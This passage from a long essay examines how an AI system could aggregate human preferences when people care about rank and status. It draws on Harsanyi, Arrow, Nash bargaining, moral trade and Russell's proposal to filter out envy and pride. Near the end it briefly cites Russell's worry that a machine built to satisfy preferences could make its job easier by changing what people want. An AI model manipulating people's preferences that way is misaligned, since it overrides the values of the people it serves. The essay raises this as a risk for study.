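Losing hurt British football fans about twice as much as winning pleased them, but an aggregator would probably be wrong to abolish football on this evidence. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices among gambles, and an evenly matched game is a gamble. A fan who would rather see the game played than called off must, by their own standards, gain more from a win than they lose from a defeat. If most fans have this preference, as their continued attendance suggests, the sum favours playing. The case for no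 contest is stronger for a war or an election fought to humiliate the other side, where many of those involved would have preferred no contest.

### Would fewer people be better?

Goetz remarked that the best way to maximize average utility when people seek status would probably be to painlessly kill everyone except one man and one woman. The reasoning is that people want to rank above others of their own sex, so each survivor would be on top. Whether the average rises as the population falls depends on how we score rank. The table shows the average for single rankings of different sizes.

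| How people score their rank | 1 person | 2 people | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being first, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Minus one's place (first = −1, second = −2) | −1 | −1.5 | −5.5 | −50.5 |
| Share of the others who are below | undefined | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of people below | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 49.5 |

Goetz is right if only first place matters, or if people count how far they are from the top. If they care about the share of others they have beaten, the average score is one half in any population of two or more. If they want as many people as possible below them, the average rises with every birth. For a fixed group of people, every order is equally good under all four ways of scoring. We can't use surveys about small changes in income to determine which one is right when the population changes.

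Adding utilities instead of averaging them creates another difficulty, because the result depends on where zero is set. If each person's utility is minus their place, so that first place gets −1 and second gets −2, every additional person lowers the total, and it is highest with no people at all. If everyone's utility is raised by 100 to represent the rest of a life worth living, the total for n people becomes 100n − n(n + 1)/2, which is highest with 99 or 100 people. When the population is fixed, adding 100 to everyone's utility doesn't change how outcomes rank.

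Harsanyi preferred average utility to total utility for questions of population. But his theorem concerns a fixed list of people, and it doesn't justify killing some of them and averaging over the rest, because the victims remain on the list with whatever utility they assign to being killed. Most people near the bottom of a ranking would presumably rather stay there than die, so an aggregator choosing for people who already exist would let them live.

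### How this differs from Arrow's theorem

Readers who know a little voting theory may suspect that all this is a version of Kenneth Arrow's famous impossibility theorem of 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that one might expect an aggregation rule to meet:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
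- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- How the rule ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. The Borda count, for example, breaks the last one, because a voter who moves one candidate from second place to last can change which of two other candidates comes out ahead.

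Arrow's rules use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Such rules have to treat a starving person's wish for a meal like a rich person's wish for another car. Sen later showed that Arrow's theorem still holds if we can measure the strength of each person's preferences but can't compare it between people. If we can compare it, adding utilities meets all the conditions.

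The race shows what the extra information can do. Take three of the possible orders:

| Order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| **B** | Ben | Carla | Ana |
| **C** | Carla | Ana | Ben |

Ben and Carla both do better in B than in A, so a majority prefers B to A. Carla and Ana both do better in C than in B, and Ana and Ben both do better in A than in C, so majority voting produces a cycle. Once we know that all three runners care equally about their places, we can add up their utilities, and A, B and C tie at a total of 6 points each. This ranking is consistent, but two of the three runners will still fail to come first.

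Arrow's problem is that rankings contain too little information for an acceptable rule, and comparable intensities can supply what is missing. But the runners' problem remains even when the aggregator knows everything about their preferences, because no outcome gives them all what they want. It also arises with only two options, where Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, as when either Charles or Francis could have Milan and each wanted it for himself.

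### Caring about what others have

Arrow saw that his first condition can be too demanding. Economists often assume that people judge a state of society only by their own consumption in it. Under that assumption, a rule for dividing a pie doesn't need to handle people who would rather have a smaller slice.

Assuming that people care only about their own income makes their preferences much easier to work out. Suppose each of three people can have a low, middling or high income, which makes 27 possible distributions. If Ana cares only about her own income, we know her whole ranking in advance: the nine distributions in which she has a high income come first, then the nine with a middling income, then the nine with a low one. If she may also care what Ben and Carla have, she could rank the 27 in more than 10²⁸ ways, even without ties. Knowing that she likes money would no longer be enough for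 an aggregator to deduce her ranking, so it would have to find out what she prefers.

Easy improvements disappear too. If people care only about their own incomes, nobody opposes giving Ana 3 more while the others keep what they have. With relative concerns, the same gift leaves Ben and Carla worse off by δ each because it raises the average by 1, so it is no longer a Pareto improvement, however small δ is. A private deal that enriches Ana and Ben can likewise leave Carla worse off, although she had no part in it.

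Majority voting also works well when the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, a restriction the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. With an odd number of voters, such preferences never produce a circle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. The encyclopedia gives the example of the three bears, who have to agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold and Baby wants it warm, so warm porridge wins. The runners' votes do go round in a circle, so A, B and C cannot be arranged along a line in this way, and there is no middle option on which the runners could compromise.

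The economist Marc Fleurbaey uses a test of fairness that also depends on people caring about their own share. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. If neither would rather have the other's basket, the division is "envy-free". A division can often pass this test when people have different tastes in fruit. But when everyone wants to be first, no ranking without ties can pass it, because whoever comes second would rather swap with whoever comes first.

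## Why bargaining and trade may not settle the conflict

If Ana cares more about winning than Ben does, adding up their utilities puts her first and gives him nothing in return. Bargaining protects Ben better, because he can refuse any deal that leaves him worse off than no deal. It also doesn't require comparing the strength of their feelings.

### Comparing a deal with no deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the problem of how two parties should divide the gains from an agreement. Take the utility that each would have if the talks failed, and subtract it from their utility under each possible deal. The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of gains:

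(u_Ana − d_Ana) × (u_Ben − d_Ben),

where u is a person's utility from the deal and d is their utility without one. A deal that gives either party no gain has a product of zero, so the solution gives something to both whenever it can. If Ben multiplies all his numbers by six, every product becomes six times larger and the same deal still comes out on top.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to shrink them to reduce suffering. Each side scores 100 if it gets everything it wants and 0 if the other side does. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting gives them an expected score of 80 and the welfarists 20. A compromise could be better for both if it mostly removed the animals that ecologists care least about, such as insects. With Tomasik's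 numbers, the Nash bargaining solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

There is less to gain when each side minds what the other gets. Suppose that Ana and Ben can share 100 units peacefully, or fight and end up with 40 each, which is 10 less than an equal share. Each values an outcome at their own holdings minus *a* times the other's. The weight *a* is the degree of positionality from the surveys, with the other person's holdings in place of the average. If Ana gets x in a peaceful division, their utilities are

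u_Ana = x − a(100 − x) and u_Ben = (100 − x) − ax,

which add up to 100(1 − a). Fighting gives them 40(1 − a) each, or 80(1 − a) together. The joint gain from peace is therefore 20(1 − a).

| *a* | Each one's utility from fighting | Each one's utility from an equal split | Joint gain from peace | Shares for Ana that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 46.7 to 53.3 |
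| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 only |

In the first two rows, the Nash solution is an equal split. In the third, peace still leaves each of them with 10 more units than fighting, but neither sees that as an improvement because they end up equal either way. If *a* is above 1, both would rather fight. At 1.2, fighting gives each of them a utility of −8, while an equal peace gives −10. Grieco's formula for rival states corresponds to *a* = k/(1 + k), which is always below 1, so such states gain at least a little by avoiding a fight in which both would lose the same amount.

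### When only rank is at stake

All six finishing orders in the race between Ana, Ben and Carla are Pareto-efficient, so unanimity can't rule any of them out. A rule that allows only changes everyone accepts would preserve whichever order they started with. If Carla started in first place, she could veto every order that moved her down.

A lottery doesn't create a gain either. If the three places are again worth 3, 2 and 1 points, an equal chance of each is worth 2 points to each runner. If the runners can expect that without a deal, any lottery that gives one of them more must give another less.

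The runners would have something to bargain over if the organisers threatened to cancel the race, leaving everyone with 0 points, unless the runners agreed on an order. The Nash solution, extended to three people, would then favour drawing lots. The product of the runners' expected points is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 if each has an equal chance of each place, but 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for any fixed order. Adding the points instead gives 6 in both cases. But the runners' gain from agreeing would come entirely from saving the race.

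### Lotteries and turns

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two people planning a Sunday afternoon. They would achieve more by working together on one project, but each would rather work alone on their own project than join the other's. They can take turns if they face this choice every week. If they face it only once, they can toss a coin, or use unequal odds if one of them needs more persuading. Either way, both may expect to do better than by working alone.

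Cooperation can give people something extra to share, but a contest for rank offers no such surplus. Taking turns can still help people who want to be first, if a second win is worth less to them than the first. Suppose Ana and Ben run two races, and each values one win at 10 and two wins at 15. If they take turns winning, each gets 10. If they toss a coin to decide each race, each has a one-quarter chance of winning both and a one-half chance of winning one, which is worth 8.75 on average.

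Now suppose that two wins are worth 25 to each of them, because each wants an unbroken record. A single coin toss to decide both races is then worth 12.5 to each, so they would rather gamble than take turns. Tomasik discusses a similar agent, which values a happy brain by the square of its size. It values a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but the desire to be the only one at the top also makes a gamble better than a split. If Francis wants to be the sole ruler of Milan, half of the duchy is worth nothing to him, while a coin toss for the whole is worth half as much as having it.

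The loser of a coin toss has a reason to back out. According to Ord, lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to trades between people with different moral views, and the remedies include deposits that cheats forfeit and repeated trading, which cheats would be shut out of. Repeated trading suits people who take turns, but it would do little to stop Charles from invading after he had lost Milan for good.

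### Paying for a higher place

When people differ in how much they care about rank, those who care more can pay the others to accept a lower one. Suppose finishing first rather than second is worth 5 units of money to Ana and 1 to Ben, and they will toss a coin if they can't agree. Compared with the toss, a certain win for Ana is worth 2.5 to her and costs Ben 0.5. Any payment from Ana to Ben between those amounts makes both better off. The Nash bargaining solution is the midpoint, 1.5, which leaves each of them better off by 1.

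Ben can still profit from exaggerating, but only up to a point. If he says winning is worth 4 to him, Ana's payment to him rises to 2.25. If he says 6, Ana no longer appears to care more, so he wins the race and has to pay her 2.75 for something worth 0.5 to him. When the aggregator only added up utilities, he could make the same false claim without paying anything.

In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), the economist Robert Frank argued that companies arrange deals like this all the time. People compare themselves with their co-workers and dislike being near the bottom. If companies paid all their workers exactly what they produced, the less productive ones would prefer to work among people like themselves, leaving the most productive with nobody to outrank. So the top workers in effect pay the others to stay. For example, if Ana produces 60 an hour and Ben produces 40, she might earn 55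 and he might earn 45, with the 5 she gives up going to him for ranking below her. *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure* (Frank 1984) had already given an example in which such an arrangement makes some workers better off and none worse off than if they all earned what they produced.

Cardoso (2007), in *Big fish in small pond or small fish in big pond?*, tested the idea on the records of 1.8 million Portuguese workers from 1991 to 2000. Cardoso found no sign that people accepted lower pay for a higher rank within their firm. They did appear to give up some pay for a more prestigious occupation in firms where job prestige varied widely. The first result is only moderate evidence against Frank, because Cardoso measured rank by pay. A raise increases a worker's pay and rank together, which could hide any pay that high-ranking workers give up.

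Frank's deals also depend on people being able to leave. Ana has to compensate Ben because he could go and work among equals. People can't easily leave a whole society, so if an AI were choosing for one, those at the top would have less reason to compensate those below them unless the AI or the government made them. Frank thought taxes could do this.

Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, imagine a society in which people buy and sell status. The number of high positions is fixed, and each position has a price. They assume that status makes people enjoy extra consumption more, for instance because it gives them access to clubs and friends that are expensive to keep up with.

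In a small example, two people with equal wealth share 100 units of consumption and two positions, one high and one low. Consuming c units gives a utility of 2√c in the high position and √c in the low one.

| Arrangement | High position: consumption and utility | Low position: consumption and utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They trade without gambling | 20; 8.9 | 80; 8.9 | 8.9 |
| They consume equal amounts | 50; 14.1 | 50; 7.1 | 10.6 |
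| They gamble before trading | 80; 17.9 | 20; 4.5 | 11.2 |

If two people only trade, the price of the high position rises until both are equally satisfied with their places. They do better on average by first holding a fair lottery in which the winner gets the high position and most of the consumption. Maximizing the sum of their utilities gives the same unequal outcome. Becker and colleagues prove this more generally, for a wide range of starting incomes. A market for status that includes such lotteries can therefore produce as much inequality as maximizing total utility.

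The proof covers a favourable case. People could gain status by owning more gold or diamonds than others, so nobody has to sell positions openly, and little is wasted if the supply is fixed and the goods have few other uses. If people can produce more of whatever confers status, they waste resources competing to produce it. And if status depends on income rank, someone who gambles and wins pushes others down without paying them, so the market outcome may no longer match the sum. The houses, cars and incomes that people compared in the surveys seem closer to these two cases than to diamonds.

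Both people in the example accept the lottery because they start out equal. Someone who is already rich enough to hold the high position has no reason to risk it. A voluntary lottery can therefore do less in a society where people already know their positions.

### Trading across different causes

People who want opposite things in one area may be able to cooperate in another. In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. Ord uses the term *moral trade* for an exchange that depends on a difference in moral views.

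Ord explicitly includes differences that come from who "I" refers to. Two mothers who both think people should put their own families first hold the same theory, but they have different aims and may be able to trade. Ord doesn't discuss rank, but the gun example suggests that rivals who each want their own group to win could agree to spend less on the contest and use the savings for something they both value. They would still have to accept that one of them will lose.

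The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, gives a formula for a similar deal. A Democrat and a Republican each divide $100 between their own party and public parks, and each has the utility

γ(own party donation − rival's party donation) + α(total given to parks),

where γ is how much they care about the party contest and α is how much they care about parks. If both give everything to their parties, the donations cancel and each has a utility of 0. If both give everything to parks, each has 200α. The party contest contributes nothing to this gain, because each side minds a rival's dollar as much as it values its own, as Ana and Ben did when *a* was 1. Two people who cared only about the contest would have no reason to make the deal.

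The formula also shows why trust matters. If γ is 2 and α is 0.5, each donor gets 100 when both keep the deal. If one cheats and donates to their party after all, the cheat gets 250 and the other donor gets −150.

When Pelc described such a swap to Americans in 2024, 86.2 per cent of those asked about party donations said they would accept it, as did 73 per cent of those asked about donations for and against abortion rights. People with stronger views were less willing, but most still agreed. No money was at stake. The most common specific worry was distrust of the other donor. Pelc also warns that polarisation makes these trades harder, because as more issues split along party lines, fewer causes have support from both sides.

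Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something they regard as sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they are more willing to exchange one sacred thing for another. England supporters who refused to bet against their team may have felt something similar. An aggregator that offered a group money in place of the victory it wants could therefore offend the group.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers how much groups could gain from moral trade after very advanced AI arrives. The gains could be enormous if the groups want different things. For example, one group might be content with a pleasant civilisation in our galaxy, while another wants as much wellbeing as possible and doesn't care where. The first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach, and each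 would get nearly everything it wanted. Superintelligent AI might also make contracts impossible to break, which would prevent the loser from backing out.

According to the essay, gains from trade are likely to be much smaller between groups that value every additional unit of resources equally and have their own exacting ideas about how to use it. Similar values can make trade harder. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and no single act can worship both. Either of them could gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. In Tomasik's version, one agent wants paperclips and another wants staples. If the first has a two-thirds chance of winning everything in a fight, it gains nothing by accepting a guaranteed two-thirds share. That changes if the fight would destroy something, or if someone invents a staple that can hold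 a paperclip.

Forethought mentions positional goods only in passing, as a reason why great wealth may not make people generous. For example, someone might want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. The essay doesn't consider how such people would trade, but they would probably find it harder than Annie and Bob do. If Annie and Bob split the available land equally, each gets half of the temples they wanted, and twice as much land would allow twice as many temples. But if two collectors each want only to have more installations than the other, an equal split gives neither a lead, however many galaxies they divide.

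### Threats

Groups that can bargain can also make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Forethought warns that if bad things count for more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, carrying out a small number of threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

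Threats work by making the other party's situation worse if the talks fail. Suppose Ana and Ben can again share 100 units, but Ana finds a way of fighting that would cost her 10 and Ben 30, leaving them with 40 and 20. If *a* is below 1, the Nash solution now gives Ana 60 units instead of 50. If *a* is exactly 1, 60 is the only share for Ana that neither of them would reject.

| *a* | Ana's utility with 60 units | Ana's utility if they fight | What fighting costs her |
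|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Many threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the person who made them. The table suggests that this protection weakens as people care more about rank. If *a* is 1, Ana is 20 ahead of Ben either way, so she doesn't mind whether he gives in. This implies that threats are a greater danger between people who want to outrank each other than between people who simply want different things, though Forethought doesn't make this connection.

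Paying people to stop doing harm can encourage others to start. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A group might likewise cultivate a rivalry so that others will pay it to make peace.

An aggregator could ignore threats by setting the no-deal outcome itself, for example as what people would have if nobody harmed anyone else. This works reasonably well for health or food, but for rank it favours whoever is already ahead, while starting from an equal chance of each place favours those who are behind. The aggregator has to choose between these starting points before the bargaining begins, and the parties will disagree about which is fair.

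### When people want other things too

Most people are not like the runners who care only about their places. At the average degree among the Costa Rican students, 0.40, Ana and Ben would gain 12 from peace, compared with 20 if neither cared what the other had. People who care little about rank can also sell it to those who care a lot. Ord points out that even people with directly opposed views on one issue can trade if there is something else on which they aren't directly opposed. Nearly everyone probably meets this condition. Bargaining should therefore be able to prevent much waste, even between rivals.

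People may be less willing to accept other things in place of rank once they are very rich. Ben might gladly let Ana finish first in return for medicine that he needs. When everyone has enough medicine, another dose is worth nothing to him, and he may not want anything else Ana can offer. Becker and colleagues find that the price of status rises as consumption grows, because the supply of status stays the same. Forethought argues more generally that people who bargain now might be satisfied with goods they will soon have enough of, but if they wait until they are rich, they may be left with only the desires that are hard to satisfy. The desire for rank could well be one of those.

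This is a reason to bargain early, while people still need things that others can supply. But an early bargain would reflect today's distribution of power. Tomasik accepts that compromises favour the powerful, since what people can demand depends on how well they would do in a fight. In the struggle over wild animals, the welfarists got 34 because they had a 20 per cent chance of winning. They would have got nothing if they had no chance of winning and nothing to trade.

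## Leaving envy and spite out of the count

The methods so far take everyone's preferences as they are, which often rewards the people who care most about rank. Adding up utilities put Ana first because her rank mattered more to her than Ben's did to him. Bargaining let people who want to outrank each other make threats at little loss to themselves. The oldest remedy is *preference filtering*, which excludes some kinds of preference, such as envy or malice, before combining the rest.

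### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi argued for adding up utilities, but he excluded some preferences from the sum. In his essay in Sen and Williams's volume, he first replaced people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. This removes mistakes, but a calm and well-informed person can still be cruel, so he also left out antisocial preferences, such as "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

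His reason was that utilitarians' duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards Ana can't oblige anyone to help her hurt Ben out of malice. Ana remains a member of the moral community, but her hostile preferences don't count towards what is good for society.

A utilitarian might want to leave spite out of the count because small gains to many spiteful people can outweigh the harm to one person. Suppose 60 of Ben's neighbours dislike him slightly, and each gains 0.02 units of utility for every unit he loses. Taking one unit from Ben gives them 1.2 units in total, so hurting him raises total utility. With more such neighbours, even weaker dislike would have the same effect.

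Harsanyi acknowledged that the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed. Smart thought even a sadist's pleasure is good in itself, and that we condemn it because sadists do so much harm. On that view, Ben is protected only as long as his losses outweigh his neighbours' enjoyment.

### Other ways to filter

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), between *personal* preferences, about what people get themselves, and *external* preferences, about what others get. If a university counts the wishes of racists when it decides whom to admit, a black applicant's chances depend partly on how much other people despise black applicants. Dworkin thought this violated utilitarianism's own principle of treating everyone as an equal. He objected to counting kind external preferences for the same reason. If people who never swim vote for a swimming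 pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' interests count twice.

Robert Goodin's "Laundering Preferences" (1986) defends filtering against the charge that it fails to respect people. A society can restrain a hostile majority after the count, by giving everyone rights that no total can override, or it can remove the hostile preferences beforehand. Goodin argued that removing them can be a way of respecting people, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone who envies a friend's success but wishes they didn't might be glad if others ignored the envy. This argument doesn't apply to people who are content with their malice.

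The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed counting happiness instead of preferences. If Ana's success makes Ben miserable, his misery counts like any other. But Ben might also be willing to give up some of his own happiness to see her fail. Ng calls this *non-affective* malice because it goes beyond anything Ben feels. He leaves it out of the count.

Harsanyi and Ng therefore disagree about the pain of envy. Harsanyi's reason for ignoring it is strongest when Ben's pain can be relieved only by making Ana worse off. It is much weaker when the aggregator could help Ben directly, since goodwill towards him is a reason to relieve his suffering whatever caused it. An aggregator could draw on both views by treating Ben's pain as a reason to help him but never as a reason to hurt Ana.

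### Russell's formula

The computer scientist Stuart Russell adapted Harsanyi's filter for machines in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell imagines a robot that serves two people, Alice and Bob, by maximizing the sum of their utilities. Each has some *intrinsic wellbeing*, w, which covers things like warmth and safety that people want without comparing themselves with anyone. Alice's utility is

U_Alice = w_Alice + C·w_Bob − E(w_Bob − w_Alice) + P(w_Alice − w_Bob),

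where C is how much she cares about Bob, E is how much she envies him and P is how proud she is of being above him. Collecting the terms for each person gives

U_Alice = (1 + E + P)·w_Alice + (C − E − P)·w_Bob.

Envy and pride both reduce the number that multiplies Bob's wellbeing. If envy (E) and pride (P) together exceed Alice's care for Bob (C), that number is negative, and her utility rises when his wellbeing falls. Suppose C is 0.2, E is 0.3 and P is 0.2, while Alice's wellbeing is 10 and Bob's is 6. Her utility is 1.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 13.2. If Bob's wellbeing falls to 5, her utility rises to 13.5, even though her own wellbeing is unchanged and she cares about him a little.

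Russell calls the formula oversimplified, and the example shows one reason. Alice is ahead of Bob and has nothing to envy, yet the envy term adds 1.2 to her utility. If we apply envy only when she is behind and pride only when she is ahead, the same numbers make pride cancel her concern for Bob's wellbeing while she is ahead, and make envy slightly outweigh it once he overtakes her.

Russell's 2019 slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* state the remedy bluntly: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". Setting E and P to zero leaves Alice with w_Alice + C·w_Bob, or 11.2 in the first example. The book more tentatively suggests giving pride and envy little or no weight, then lists several reasons for doubt.

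To see what the filter achieves, suppose that neither person cares about the other, so C is zero for both. Let k be a person's envy and pride together. The robot then maximizes

(1 + k_Alice − k_Bob)·w_Alice + (1 − k_Alice + k_Bob)·w_Bob.

If Alice and Bob are equally envious and proud, the k's cancel and filtering changes nothing. The three runners' preferences canceled in the same way, since their points added up to 6 in every finishing order. Filtering matters when one person is more envious or proud than the other. The table shows how much weight the robot gives each person's wellbeing if Bob has no envy or pride.

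| Alice's envy and pride (k) | Weight on Alice, unfiltered | Weight on Bob, unfiltered | Weight on each, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the unfiltered robot would rather give Alice one unit than give Bob two. In the third, it would make no effort to help Bob, and in the last, it would hurt him only because Alice likes it. The filter prevents all this and removes any advantage Alice could gain by exaggerating her envy.

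### What the filter needs to know

Russell points out that a machine may struggle to tell an Alice who cares a lot but is also envious from one who cares only a little. Suppose the first has C = 0.5 and k = 0.25, and the second has C = 0.2 and no envy or pride. Their utilities are

1.25·w_Alice + 0.25·w_Bob and w_Alice + 0.2·w_Bob.

The first utility function is 1.25 times the second, so both Alices would make the same choices. Either would give up one unit of wellbeing only if Bob gained more than five. Filtering changes the first Alice's utility to w_Alice + 0.5·w_Bob and leaves the second's unchanged. Suppose the robot can take 1.3 units from Alice to give a selfish Bob 1. It should do so for the first Alice, because a unit for Bob now adds 1.5 to the sum of their utilities, but not for the second, because it adds only 1.2. The filter's result therefore depends on a fact about Alice's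 motives that can't be inferred from her choices.

The filter can also overrule a preference that everyone shares. Suppose Alice and Bob can either have 40 units of wellbeing each or toss a coin that gives the winner 100 and the loser nothing. They feel no pride, but each loses half a unit of utility for every unit they are behind. The toss therefore gives each of them an even chance of 100 or −50, an average of 25, so both prefer the equal split. A robot that ignores envy values the toss at 50 each and imposes it. Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities required the aggregator to agree with people whenever they are unanimous. Here he could keep that requirement only by applying it to the filtered preferences, which neither Alice nor Bob has.

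Filtering would not end all competition for rank either. In a review of the book, Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, interpreted Russell as down-weighting envy partly because not everyone can have positional goods. Down-weighting envy would help with cars that people buy to outshine their neighbours, but not with houses by the sea, which even people who don't care about status compete for.

### Envy and injustice

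Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences to exclude surprisingly includes resentment. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished resentment from envy. An envious person is hostile to someone else's greater good even when it takes nothing from them. A person who resents having less believes that the difference comes from unjust institutions or someone's wrongdoing, and should be able to say why. Excluding resentment from the aggregation would therefore exclude a slave's complaint against the owner.

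People often disagree about which of the two they are seeing. In 1974, Margaret Thatcher dismissed egalitarianism as "the politics of envy" (Archer, Thomas and Engelen, *The Politics of Envy*). Anyone who benefits from an inequality has a reason to call complaints about it envy, and a filter that excludes envy would make that reason much stronger.

Behaviour may not settle the dispute. An experiment in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used a money-burning game in which the targets had looked up answers from a language model. Each token a player spent removed five from the target, so a player could wipe out the target's whole bonus with half their own tokens. The experimenters designed the game so that the main motive for spending tokens would be a belief that the target didn't deserve the bonus. An aggregator that saw only the payment couldn't distinguish a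 player with that belief from one who hates to see anybody do well.

Archer and his co-authors set out Christopher Morgan-Knapp's argument that envy of other people's possessions always rests on a mistake. On his account, enviers see a rival's advantage as both undeserved and a poor reflection on themselves. It can't be both, because an undeserved advantage doesn't reflect on the envier's worth, and one that does must be at least partly deserved. Miriam Bankovsky replies that an undeserved advantage can still damage the envier's self-esteem, especially in a society where wealth brings respect and poverty brings shame. Both may be right, since people can suffer from being treated as if they were worth less than their neighbours even when they aren't. An aggregator should take that harm into account even if the envy rests on a mistake.

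Rawls accounted for this harm without letting envy decide what is just. He imagined people choosing the principles of a society while free of envy, and then asked whether the resulting society would produce dangerous amounts of it. He thought some inequalities are so great that they wound people's self-respect, and that nobody could reasonably ask those people to overcome their bitterness. He called envy in such conditions excusable. An aggregator could likewise ignore envy when it compares outcomes, and then check whether the winning outcome would humiliate anyone. This check would give it a reason to reconsider the coin toss that left either Alice or Bob with nothing.

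Archer and his co-authors also argue that envy can help people recognise injustice. If they are right, an aggregator should check envious preferences for signs of injustice before discarding them, without assuming that the envious person has correctly identified what is wrong.

### Catching up, achieving and winning

The word "envy" covers wants that an aggregator should treat differently. Kant defined it as distress at others' wellbeing "even though it does not detract from one's own", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on envy. Philosophers disagree about whether envy must also include wanting the rival to lose the envied good.

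Psychologists avoid this dispute by distinguishing two forms of envy. Lange and Protasi, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on the value of envy*, review evidence that both begin with a painful comparison. *Benign* envy makes people try to raise themselves to the other person's level, and *malicious* envy makes them try to pull the other person down. In Russell's formula, Bob's envy shrinks by the same amount whether he gains a unit or Alice loses one, but a benign envier wants only to gain. An aggregator could ignore any wish that Alice fall and still count Bob's wish to catch up, since everyone who only wants to catch up can succeed.

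Lange and Protasi report that envy is more likely to be malicious when people think the other person's advantage is undeserved, although the evidence is partly mixed. This makes filtering out malice awkward, because the most hostile envy may also be the most likely to contain a complaint about justice. But the complaint may be an excuse, since Lange and Protasi also suggest that people who already dislike someone may talk themselves into thinking that person's success is undeserved.

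Pride needs similar care. If Ana is proud of running a marathon in under four hours, the aggregator can check whether she would mind Ben doing it too. If she wouldn't, her pride counts as part of her own wellbeing and not against his. Often the answer will be less clear, because four hours is an achievement partly because many runners can't manage it. Russell worries that pride and envy may be essential for self-esteem, particularly in their milder forms, self-respect and admiration for others. Rawls criticized a clearer case, in which people who are better off begrudge others benefits that they themselves don't need and couldn't use.

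A wish to win can also be harmless. Ana wants to outplay Ben at chess, which is different from wanting him to be worse off, and she would probably be sorry to win because he had fallen ill. If an aggregator deleted her wish to win and Ben's, it might find no reason for them to play. It can instead count the wish they share, for a game in which both try to win, and leave the result to them. It could do the same for football fans, but it would not help a supporter who wants the trophy without a match.

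### Is a filtered AI still serving people?

Phil Goetz, who imagined the two AIs described at the start of this report, rejected attempts to correct people's desire for status. He counted status as a value in its own right because some people choose it even when they could exchange it for other things. People who worry about AI's goals insist that an AI must keep its most basic goal of serving what humans value. Goetz argued that protecting this goal would be pointless if the AI could change what humans value. An AI that dismissed the desire for status as a false value would also need some way to tell real values from false ones.

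This is a strong objection to an AI that re-educates people, and Russell gives a reason to fear one. A machine built to satisfy preferences can make its task easier by changing them, and it would have an especially strong incentive to change preferences that can't all be satisfied. Russell would prefer machines to respect people's views about *how* their preferences may change. For example, many people would accept the effects of travel or hard thinking because they don't know in advance how their preferences will change.

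Harsanyi's filter, however, doesn't require the AI to change anyone. Harsanyi accepted that malice might be among a person's true preferences, so he didn't need to call it a mistake. A person can have a preference that others have no obligation to satisfy. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* makes a related distinction about people who harm themselves. Harsanyi says he has no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, but also no right to use force to stop the alcoholic from drinking. Similarly, an AI could decline to help Ben outrank Ana while leaving him free to train harder than she does.

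I find no better answer to Goetz in this literature, but its strength depends on how much the AI controls. Someone who can't get a drink from Harsanyi can go to a bar. If an AI allocated all the houses, jobs and honours in a society, ignoring Ben's wish would be much the same as refusing it. The answer therefore works best for an AI that leaves people free to pursue rank themselves. Even then, the AI would serve only the part of people's values that a moral principle permits.

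### Kind preferences, and who draws the line

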